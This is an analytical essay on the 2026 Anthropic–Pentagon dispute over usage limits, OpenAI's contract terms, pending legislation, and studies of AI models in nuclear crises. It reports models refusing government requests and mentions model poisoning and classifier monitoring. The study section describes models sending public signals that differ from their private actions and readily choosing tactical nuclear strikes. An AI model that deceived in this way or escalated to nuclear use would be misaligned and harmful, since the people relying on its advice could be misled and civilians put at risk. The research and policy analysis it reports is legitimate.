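In the best-known part of his account, Michael says he described the 90-second missile attack and Anthropic's leaders conceded that it might be an exception. He says they added, "just call me every time something happens and you need an exception". Anthropic told Semafor that this was "patently false", according to Pirate Wires. Michael answered that 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

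The complaint then became a formal ground for the exclusion. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a declaration on 24 March, he said the phrase referred to the demand for telephone calls, which he said was made at the meeting on 4 December. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any such role beyond the usage policy.

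Even if Michael remembers the meeting correctly, his formal accusation goes further than his account of it. In his account, Anthropic improvises an answer to a hypothetical question and offers a way to relax a limit. The memorandum describes this as claiming the right to approve operations. Still, the suggestion would have been a bad one if Anthropic made it. Nobody can phone a company and get an answer within 90 seconds of a missile attack, so an officer would have to break the contract or do without the model. The call would also require a company employee to judge a live operation, which is what the government objects to.

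Breaking the contract would not have stopped Claude from working, since Anthropic could neither see what military users asked it nor switch it off. Michael feared that Anthropic could still interfere. He told Pirate Wires that after the raid on Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir how the military had used Claude. By his account, the executive implied that Anthropic might withdraw the software or add a guardrail if it disapproved. Anthropic called this false and said it had raised only routine technical matters with partners. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. In remarks quoted by SecurityWeek, he said he wanted a supplier "who's not going to wig out in the middle".

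The evidence in the California case contradicts the fear of a sudden shutdown. Claude does not change once the Pentagon has installed it. The government eventually stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. The district court replied that the same was true of many of the military's software suppliers.

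A refusal by the model itself is a more realistic danger. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. A refusal in combat could be much more serious. An "any lawful use" clause would not prevent one, because it changes what the customer may ask for without changing how the model is trained. The Pentagon would need a separate requirement on refusals.

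### The comparison with other suppliers

In the government's view, an AI model is another piece of military equipment, and its maker has no more right than an aircraft manufacturer to decide which missions are acceptable. Companies that make bombs deliver what the military ordered but don't choose the targets, and the military takes responsibility for how the bombs are used.

Software contracts nevertheless commonly limit what the customer may do. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises contractors, expected the new clause to create tension with "common commercial safety guardrails" and acceptable-use policies. Contractors also negotiate what the Pentagon may do with their software and technical data, to protect trade secrets. The government can answer that these trade-secret terms protect the supplier's property, whereas Anthropic's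 limits would determine which lawful operations the military may carry out.

That answer works better for surveillance than for autonomous weapons. Anthropic's position on surveillance was a judgment about what a democracy should allow, but on weapons it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, which is closer to a manufacturer's warning about a missile's range. The Pentagon can still say that it should judge reliability itself. It and its cloud providers already test each Claude model before approving it for use, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests. But Hegseth's 30-day target leaves less time for testing, which makes Anthropic's warning harder to dismiss.

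### Dependence on a single supplier

A supplier's limits can do more harm when the customer can't easily switch to another product. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. Staff can switch from an unsuitable office tool to another, but a targeting system in use during a war is harder to replace. Thayer argues that a supplier's power to withhold or change such technology creates a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

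Yet the Pentagon had worked with Claude under the same two limits since 2024 and, according to the district court, had consistently praised the company. Michael told Pirate Wires that the Biden officials who signed the first agreements were "asleep at the wheel". This does not explain the later $200 million agreement, which dates from July 2025, six months into President Trump's second term.

The government's better reply rests on its plans. A ban on autonomous weapons restricts the military little while staff use a model to summarise documents, but much more once the military wants AI to direct swarms of drones. Michael said on a podcast quoted by SecurityWeek that he needed a partner for autonomous systems "because someday it'll be real". The two years of cooperation therefore show that Anthropic's limits had not yet hindered much of the military's work, but they are weak evidence about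 the next ten years.

The Pentagon could also have bought from another supplier, and the district court treated its freedom to do so as undisputed. The government responded that ending its own purchases would not address the risk from Claude inside other contractors' products. The judge found that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary purchasing rules seemed able to handle it.

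Hegseth's strategy includes a remedy for dependence on a single company. The Department of War memorandum orders officials to buy systems with replaceable parts, so that they can change a component "at commercial velocity". The agreements of May 2026 with several other companies served the same purpose. If the military has enough suppliers, it can work around one company's refusal, and the argument from dependence gives little reason to forbid that refusal. The argument is stronger if the leading companies all refuse the same uses. This was a real possibility in early 2026, because OpenAI had sought protections similar to Anthropic's. An "any lawful use" term in every contract would guard against a shared refusal in a way that a second supplier could not.

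## The case for limits set by the supplier

Anthropic claimed that a company selling to the military may rule out certain uses, as long as it names them in advance and leaves the customer free to buy elsewhere. It did not claim a right to decide how the United States fights. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the appeals court in Washington, accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. It says that if the two cannot agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together".

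Freedom of contract would protect a foolish limit as well as a sensible one, so Anthropic also gave reasons for its two limits. It argued that the law has not caught up with what AI can do in surveillance, and that the models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A reader could accept either reason without the other.

### What Anthropic was willing to allow

By the end of the negotiations, Anthropic had agreed to a wide range of military work. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), issued on 27 February, supported every lawful national security use except the two in dispute. The day before, Amodei had written that he supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy", and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical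 too.

An Anthropic spokesman told Semafor that every version of the company's proposed language would also have allowed missile defence "and similar uses". Such an exception would not have satisfied Michael. In messages that became public on 30 June, quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), he called the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and told Amodei that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. He had a point, since a system that picks out and shoots down incoming drones could also help in an attack. Any exception for defence would have left officers to work out whether a system counted as defensive.

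Anthropic also argued that, as far as it knew, its limits had not affected any government mission so far. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it accepted the Pentagon's position that Anthropic had barred uses "recently deemed essential", according to the order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But the judges cited only Hegseth's January memorandum, a general demand for models without usage limits. The memorandum is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do, but it does not identify any operation that Anthropic's terms had prevented.

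### Surveillance and the gap in the law

In his January essay, Amodei imagined a powerful AI that reads billions of conversations to "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He wanted "bright red lines" against such abuses in democracies as well as dictatorships. The contract dispute was about data that the government can already buy, a more ordinary concern.

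Amodei pointed out that American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, but AI can combine millions of them into a full picture of each person's life. "That isn't illegal; it was just never useful before the era of AI," he said in an interview transcribed by Versolexis.

The argument is that people have had much of their privacy because surveillance was difficult. Following one suspect used to take a team of officers, so nobody needed a law against following everyone. Once software makes it easy to follow everyone, the practice may still be lawful even though no legislature decided to allow it. An "any lawful use" term then lets the military do something that lawmakers may never have considered. In an email quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told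 Michael that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also worried that Claude might accidentally collect more information about Americans than the person using it intended.

One difficulty is that Congress has known about these purchases for years. Amodei himself mentions that members of both parties oppose them. Congress may have failed to keep up, or it may have chosen to leave the practice alone, and a supplier has no special ability to tell which. Anthropic also called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, so it would presumably refuse even if Congress expressly authorised it. Its limit would then be a private company's moral refusal rather than a stopgap until lawmakers act.

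### Weapons and the limits of the technology

Amodei's argument about weapons was technical. He said that today's systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved, according to WBUR (2026). A model can handle a thousand cases well and fail on the next, and its makers often cannot predict which case it will fail on. If a model makes a mistake in a summary, an analyst may notice it, but a fully autonomous weapon can attack without anyone's approval, so a mistake can kill people before anyone sees it.

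A supplier has some authority to set limits because it knows how its product behaves. However, Anthropic said in its complaint, reposted by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), that it had never tested Claude for either of the excluded uses. That is a good reason not to vouch for the product, but it also means that Anthropic was relying on its general knowledge of language models rather than on trials showing that Claude fails as a weapon.

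The limit on weapons was at least partly temporary. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but Amodei said the department had not accepted. He was also concerned about oversight. He doubted that autonomous weapons could be relied on to exercise the judgment that trained soldiers show every day, and he wanted safeguards that did not yet exist. A more accurate model would not meet this concern without those safeguards.

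### The OpenAI agreement

OpenAI published parts of its own agreement on 28 February, the day after reaching it. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" that rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's.

The contract is less absolute than the red lines. It lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes" and ties each limit to existing rules. The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, but this clause imposes no limit where none of them requires it. The contract also cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires systems to be rigorously tested in realistic conditions before use.

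The original wording on surveillance was weak. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing laws and orders. An agency could have argued that publicly sold data is not private and that its own procedures were a constraint. Observers soon suspected that OpenAI had settled for less than Anthropic wanted. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* records speculation that the safeguards might be "completely toothless", because Hegseth had just refused to concede the same points to Anthropic.

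OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement within days. Under the text published on 2 March, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government.

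Amodei's harshest criticism came before the amendment. In a message to staff on 27 February, quoted by the district court, he called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as "just straight up lies". On 5 March he apologised for the message's tone and called it "an out-of-date assessment". According to Dataconomy, Amodei wrote in a memo that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data".

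If so, the Pentagon conceded to OpenAI much of what it had just refused Anthropic, because the March amendment expressly covers purchased data. This makes it easier to believe the people at Anthropic who thought they had been "within inches of a deal", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put it. The wording still differs in an important way, because Anthropic's phrase would have covered bulk analysis whatever the user intended, while OpenAI's clause depends on the user's intent.

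OpenAI had already defended its approach before Amodei's "safety theater" message leaked. It argued mainly that the contract is only one of several safeguards. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud under its own safety controls, including programs called classifiers that screen for forbidden uses. It also has security-cleared staff working alongside the government. It does not put models on "edge" devices such as drones, and it argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. It criticised unnamed rivals for relying mainly on usage policies.

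That criticism applies to Anthropic, which could not see how the military used Claude. The military version had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the district court found that Anthropic had no access to the scores and that the monitor could not intervene. OpenAI's terms were less strict than Anthropic's, but OpenAI says it was better able to check that the Pentagon followed them.

OpenAI's position has weak points too. A drone with a working data link could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre, so supplying models only through the cloud does not exclude every autonomous weapon. OpenAI also said that its contract holds the Pentagon to the law and policy of the time, even if they change later, but in the published extracts only the weapons directive has a date that clearly fixes one version. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon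 case* (Constantin, 2026), a presidential memorandum in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. If officials treat a stricter classifier as a modification, OpenAI may no longer have the discretion that it described in February.

### What Google and xAI accepted

Much less is public about Google and xAI. Michael said in early March that he wanted to give every supplier "the same exact terms" because he needed more than one supplier, Fortune reported. Google and xAI both joined the agreements of 1 May, after Hegseth had made the "any lawful use" term mandatory, so they presumably accepted it.

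Google and xAI may have obtained something more. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every lab, and either of them could be the company that reported a human oversight clause in May. But neither has published contract language as OpenAI did.

| Company | Stated limit | Where it appears | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before its exclusion | No mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons | Usage policy for defence customers | Anthropic |
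| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data. No independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | Contract of 27 February 2026, as amended in March | OpenAI and the Pentagon together. The Pentagon might loosen the weapons limit alone by changing its policy, though OpenAI disputes this |
| Google | Lawful use. The company has published no further contract limit | Pentagon announcement of 1 May 2026 | Congress can change the law, and the Pentagon its own policies. Any power Google has to waive a limit is not public |
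| xAI | Lawful use. The company has published no further contract limit | Pentagon announcement of 1 May 2026, under SpaceX | As for Google |

### One request under each set of terms

Suppose a Pentagon office buys location records for a million American phones and asks a model to profile the owners. The file contains no names, only a code for each phone with places and times. The model can infer an owner's home address from where the phone is at night, then find a name by matching the address with property records. It can add the person's workplace, doctor and church, any protests the person attended, and the other phones that are often nearby. If an analyst needed an hour for each profile, the job would keep 500 people busy for a year, and the need for so much labor used to protect most of the people in the file.

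Anthropic's terms would forbid the job even if every step were lawful, because it is mass surveillance of Americans. The office could go ahead only if Anthropic agreed to change the contract. A request to find one foreign spy among the million would be harder to classify, since Anthropic supports counterintelligence but the method is still bulk analysis. The phrase that the Pentagon reportedly wanted to delete would probably have ruled out that request too. Anthropic would not see either request, so it would depend on the office to follow the contract or on Claude to refuse.

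Under OpenAI's agreement, the NSA would need a new contract to use the service to build profiles of Americans from purchased data. Another office might have found a way to do it under the February text, but the March amendment appears to forbid deliberately monitoring Americans with purchased data. The clause covers only intentional surveillance, so the office would have a better chance if it said it was looking for foreigners and that the profiles of Americans were a by-product. OpenAI might notice a million profiles through its classifiers, and it says it could end the contract over a breach.

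With Google or xAI, the office would mainly have to ask its own lawyers. If they decided the purchase and analysis were lawful, an "any lawful use" term would give the supplier no grounds to object. The model might still refuse because of its training, or an unpublished clause might forbid the work. Otherwise the profiling could go ahead, and it would be legal if Amodei is right about the law.

### Whether a supplier's limit is a veto

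The main objection is that unelected executives would gain a veto over public policy. Michael directed this objection at Amodei, accusing him of having a "God complex" and of wanting "to personally control the U.S military" (Fortune, 2026).

The military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) drew on experience to support Michael in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. At the headquarters of the international force in Kabul, the blogger had to plan around "national caveats", the restrictions that allied governments put on their own troops. A district might have 2,500 soldiers, of whom only 100 could go on combat missions. Each restriction may have had a good reason, but together they made planning miserable. Several AI suppliers with different rules could also make planning miserable.

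The comparison also slightly supports Anthropic's position. The coalition accepted troops with restrictions because it preferred them to having no troops from those countries, and commanders who knew the restrictions could plan around them. The Pentagon could likewise accept a model with restrictions or refuse it. Unlike Anthropic, though, the governments that set the caveats in Afghanistan were elected.

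Anthropic's better reply is that its limits left Congress and the president free to adopt any policy, though the government would have to carry it out without Claude. This reply was weaker in February, before the Pentagon had a replacement, and it would be weak again if every lab refused the same uses. That is possible, since OpenAI wrote that several other frontier labs generally shared its red lines.

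The Pentagon's own conduct weakens the charge of a veto. In remarks quoted by Techdirt, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in March that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". Amodei also left individual operations to the military. But both executives ruled out broad types of use, and the Pentagon signed OpenAI's version. The Pentagon could argue that OpenAI's limits only restate the law, while Anthropic's added to it. That fairly describes the weapons clause, but it is harder to defend for the March clause on purchased data if, as Amodei says, the government may lawfully buy and analyse such data.

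Officials are more accountable than company executives, but they can also have private interests. The Next Web reported that financial disclosures show Michael held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. This does not establish that the stock influenced his decisions, but the public has to rely on ethics rules and oversight to know that it didn't.

In an interview published by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei argued that Congress should establish formal guardrails because the technology is outpacing the law. Until it does, he sees a supplier's limits as useful, especially where no other rule applies. A European lab that refused a military use would also be relying on its contract, since, as Constantin pointed out, the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

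Supporters of supplier limits should also worry that suppliers can easily drop them. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), told the appeals court that Anthropic's advocacy for guardrails on domestic surveillance was important. Yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all loosened their own rules on military work since 2024. The people in the location file have no contract with any of these companies, so they can't stop a supplier from waiving its limit and may never find out that it did.

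## The case for limits set by Congress, and the case for refusing military work

A company can waive the limits in its usage policy, and a defence secretary can rewrite the Pentagon's own rules. Some critics of both sides therefore want Congress to write the limits into law, which would bind every supplier and every later secretary. Rosen argues that contracts cannot replace laws. OpenAI negotiated its safeguards hurriedly, in private and without congressional oversight, and neither its terms nor Anthropic's protected foreigners from mass surveillance. Other critics think the labs should not supply the military at all, or should at least stay out of targeting.

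Michael and Amodei have both said that Congress should set limits. An "any lawful use" term would automatically exclude any use that Congress banned, but the law currently forbids rather little.

### What the rules on autonomous weapons require

No act of Congress bans fully autonomous weapons. The main restraint is a 2012 Pentagon policy, updated in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The policy requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. A weapon that cannot keep to the time and area its commander intended must stop the attack or request more operator input.

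Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. Michael, as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is one of the three at the development stage, so when he says the government's existing safeguards should be enough, he is partly vouching for his own judgment.

One exemption from this senior review covers systems that defend an occupied base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects, not people. Michael's example of a drone swarm descending on a sleeping base closely matches this exemption. His department's directive distinguishes defensive from offensive weapons, a distinction Michael had rejected.

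The directive is less restrictive than its reputation suggests. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The revision kept the central phrase about human judgment, and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it missed the chance to clarify what the phrase means. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic noted that high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive also does not apply to cyber capabilities or to software that is not part of a weapon.

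Suppose a model draws up a list of 200 targets and an officer approves each one after looking at it for ten seconds. The officer must still follow the law of war, which requires care to spare civilians. But the directive requires no senior review, because a person chose every target. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not have stopped this either. Many people would object that ten seconds is too short for a real decision. Rosen thinks that neither law nor policy has dealt with the danger to civilians from AI that proposes targets.

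A secretary can change the directive without asking Congress. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 instructing the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

### What the rules on surveillance allow

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government needs a warrant from a judge for many searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location records from the phone company. The case did not concern records that the government buys. Apps and advertisers collect much of the same data and sell it to data brokers, who resell it to anyone willing to pay. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant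 for commercial data.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 covers wiretaps and similar methods. To target a person inside the United States, an agency normally needs an order from a special court. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which lets agencies target foreigners abroad without individual orders. Agencies also collect the messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners. The act mainly regulates interception and the data that companies must hand over, so it places few limits on buying data from a broker. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 leaves a similar gap. It restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but a broker that obtained the data from an app can usually sell it to the government.

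Under internal rules approved by the attorney general, Pentagon intelligence units need a reason connected to an authorised mission to collect or keep information about Americans. But the rules treat any information the public can buy as publicly available, which makes it easier to collect.

A military counterintelligence office might want to know who visits both a naval base and a foreign consulate. It would ordinarily need a warrant for each person to get location histories from phone companies, and it has no suspects to name. It could instead buy a data broker's file of phone locations for the whole city and use a model to find the phones that went to both places, identify their owners and suggest why they went. The Defense Intelligence Agency interprets *Carpenter* as not requiring a warrant for such a purchase. One of the owners may be selling secrets, but most are probably sailors'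 relatives renewing passports or applying for visas.

The office would say that catching spies is its job and that any advertiser could have bought the same file. A critic would say that it bought the file to avoid needing a judge's approval. The dispute predates language models, but they make it more pressing. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency reported only five searches of Americans' location data in two and a half years, whereas a model could run the consulate search every night for every base in the country.

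In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying much of the data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never passed it. The House vote makes it hard to argue that lawmakers simply overlooked this gap in the law.

### The bills of 2026

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March, two weeks after the Pentagon designated Anthropic. The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) describes bans on autonomous weapons that kill "without human authorization", on using AI to spy on Americans, and on using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The text that Responsible Statecraft quotes is weaker on weapons, because it forbids killing "without appropriate levels of human judgment", the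 same phrase the directive uses. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for an hour in a chosen valley has exercised judgment but has not authorised any particular attack.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand announced a broader bill on 2 June, with no co-sponsors, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). It would bar most fully autonomous weapons and the use of AI for domestic surveillance, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. It would also keep AI out of nuclear targeting. Senator Adam Schiff proposed another bill, and Senator Mark Kelly wrote one with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. All are Democrats, and Republicans control Congress, so none of these bills had much chance of passing on its own.

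The better route was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version with a framework based largely on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and partly on Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority had accepted the framework into the base text. Slotkin told NOTUS that a controversial measure would not have got that far.

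The framework would write the directive's review process into law, so that a secretary could no longer drop it. It also begins to define human judgment. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system must keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses in a central repository. AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

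Liang points out two weaknesses. The framework relies on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Its protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in the other Democratic bills, although existing law restricts surveillance the least.

The Senate Armed Services Committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons. The committee's summary also calls for a department-wide system for running AI agents "at scale and speed". People who want Congress to set the limits therefore have to accept that it may approve what Anthropic refused.

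Several members also tried to stop the government from punishing a company for its limits. In March Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed to forbid agencies from blacklisting firms that refuse to let their technology be used in ways that could harm Americans. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it 25 to 16, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Liccardo's office presented the proposal as a protection for companies in an area where Congress "has not meaningfully legislated".

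A narrower amendment from Representative George Whitesides, listed by the House Armed Services Committee, would require the Pentagon to notify a security-cleared domestic supplier and let it respond when the department acts on a supply chain risk. By late July the draft defence bill also directly addressed the Anthropic case with a ban on designating a domestic company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Hegseth acted under two statutes, so a ban added to only one of them would leave a future secretary free to use the other.

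The House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On AI weapons, the version its committee approved in June mostly required the Pentagon to update its own directive. The Senate's bill stalled in July, when Senate leaders withdrew the motion to begin debate (BillTrack50, 2026).

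Negotiators then produced a $1.141 trillion compromise, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). The 8 December text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Its procurement and research titles have sections on autonomous vessels and on data security for AI, but no section heading in them mentions human judgment or supply chain designations. This is weak evidence that negotiators dropped those measures, since defence bills usually put AI and contracting rules in later titles.

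More than a year after the Pentagon first demanded "all lawful uses", none of these limits had become law. In that time the military used Claude in a war and then replaced it. This delay is the best argument for letting suppliers set limits in the meantime, which is essentially what Liccardo argued.

### The case for refusing the work

A good statute would not satisfy people who think a lab should not help with killing even when the law permits it. In 2018 Google's employees asked their company to leave Project Maven. Protesters in 2026 mostly asked for less. In late February, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their companies to join Anthropic in refusing domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. On 13 March employees of the same two companies filed a brief for Anthropic, in their personal capacities, at the U.S. Court of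 Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. A group of Catholic theologians and ethicists filed another. Anthropic's model was then in use in the Iran war, so the briefs show support for limits but not for leaving military work.

Humanitarian organisations have mostly addressed governments. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict well enough. In October 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general called on states to conclude one by 2026. Human Rights Watch objected to the 2023 directive partly because it lets the United States keep developing autonomous weapons as long as officials follow existing law and procedure. Like Rosen, these organisations argue for better law, though on an international scale. Their arguments also support one premise of the case for refusal, that a weapon can be lawful and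 still unacceptable.

What happened with Claude gives more support to the case for refusing military work. The military could use the model to help find targets in Iran without breaking either of Anthropic's two limits, and Amodei could not say whether Claude had played any part in the Minab school strike. A critic can reasonably say that a company in this position shares responsibility for results it has almost no control over. Narrow limits may make this worse by reassuring staff and customers about work the limits do not cover.

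A lab could also refuse only part of the work. Google tried to separate offensive work from other work in 2018, but that distinction is harder to enforce with a general-purpose model, which can summarise a file on a bombing target as well as a travel policy. Dividing the work by network would be more practical. A lab could supply GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal where staff mostly do paperwork, and stay off the classified networks where Maven runs. But it would give up influence over the uses that worry it most, as well as a good deal of money.

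Supporters of military work reply that if a lab refuses, less careful suppliers will do the work instead. They have a strong case, since other suppliers took over when Google left Project Maven and again when the Pentagon removed Claude. A lab that stays can at least bargain over terms, as OpenAI did when it won a clause on purchased data, and train its model to refuse some requests.

Those who would refuse military work have a moral answer and a practical one. The moral answer is that being replaceable does not excuse anyone for taking part in a harm. A chemist who declines to make a poison has done the right thing even if another chemist makes it the next day. This argument persuades people who care most about their own part in a harm, but it is much less persuasive to those who care only whether the harm happens.

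The practical answer is that the reply depends on each lab acting alone. If every company says that a rival would do the work worse, none refuses and the military never has to bargain. The signers of the open letter wanted to prevent this by showing employees at each company where the others stood. Replacing Claude took seven months even with three willing labs, so a shared refusal would have disrupted the Pentagon's work far more.

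A joint refusal would not have left the Pentagon without AI, however. The military could still run open-weight models on its own computers. The government might also try to compel a lab to supply it, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. A joint refusal could delay the military and leave it with weaker models, but keeping AI out of targeting for good would probably require a change in the law.

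## Whether the models are reliable enough, and whether limits can be enforced

Amodei opposed fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models are too unpredictable to attack without a person's approval. Anthropic had not tested Claude as a weapon, so support for his claim has to come from other people's experiments. The case for supplier limits also assumes that limits still have some effect on a classified network, where the supplier may see very little. The evidence on both points is incomplete, and some of the best evidence became public only because Anthropic sued.

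### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and chose both a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither side could see what the other was about to do. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this had happened.

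All three models readily used nuclear weapons. Claude used tactical ones, meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying cities, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once and Claude never did. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing.

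The most worrying result for a military buyer is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but only 17 per cent of the time in games without one. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost every match against the other two models. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had usually threatened more than it did, and lost to a nuclear attack on the final turn. An official who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines could also underestimate how likely it is to use nuclear weapons.

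These percentages come from about a dozen games per model. The scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines, so something other than the deadline may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. No people played the same game for comparison. Payne considers the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but the leaders who held back in real crises knew that real cities were at stake.

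A much larger study found far less willingness to use nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight American and Chinese models what a particular country should do in each. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. They gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. But depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers recommended either threatening or using nuclear force.

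The two studies probably reached different results mostly because they were designed differently. Payne's models had to win a long contest against an opponent who could exploit restraint, while the models in the larger study answered one question at a time and never faced the consequences. The studies also used different versions of Claude and Gemini. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that a model's caution in one setting is poor evidence of its caution in another.

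The larger study also measured whether a model's advice stayed the same when a prompt was repeated, which would matter to a commander even in a minor crisis. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. On 11 per cent, they ranged from no escalation to a nuclear threat or strike. An officer who asks only once sees one answer and the reason given for it, with no sign that the next answer might have been the opposite.

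Staff could ask a model the same question five times and distrust any advice that changes. This would help, but consistent advice can still be bad. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in a crisis, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Jensen and colleagues also found that models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. They do not call this a bias, because North Korea may have more reason to make nuclear threats.

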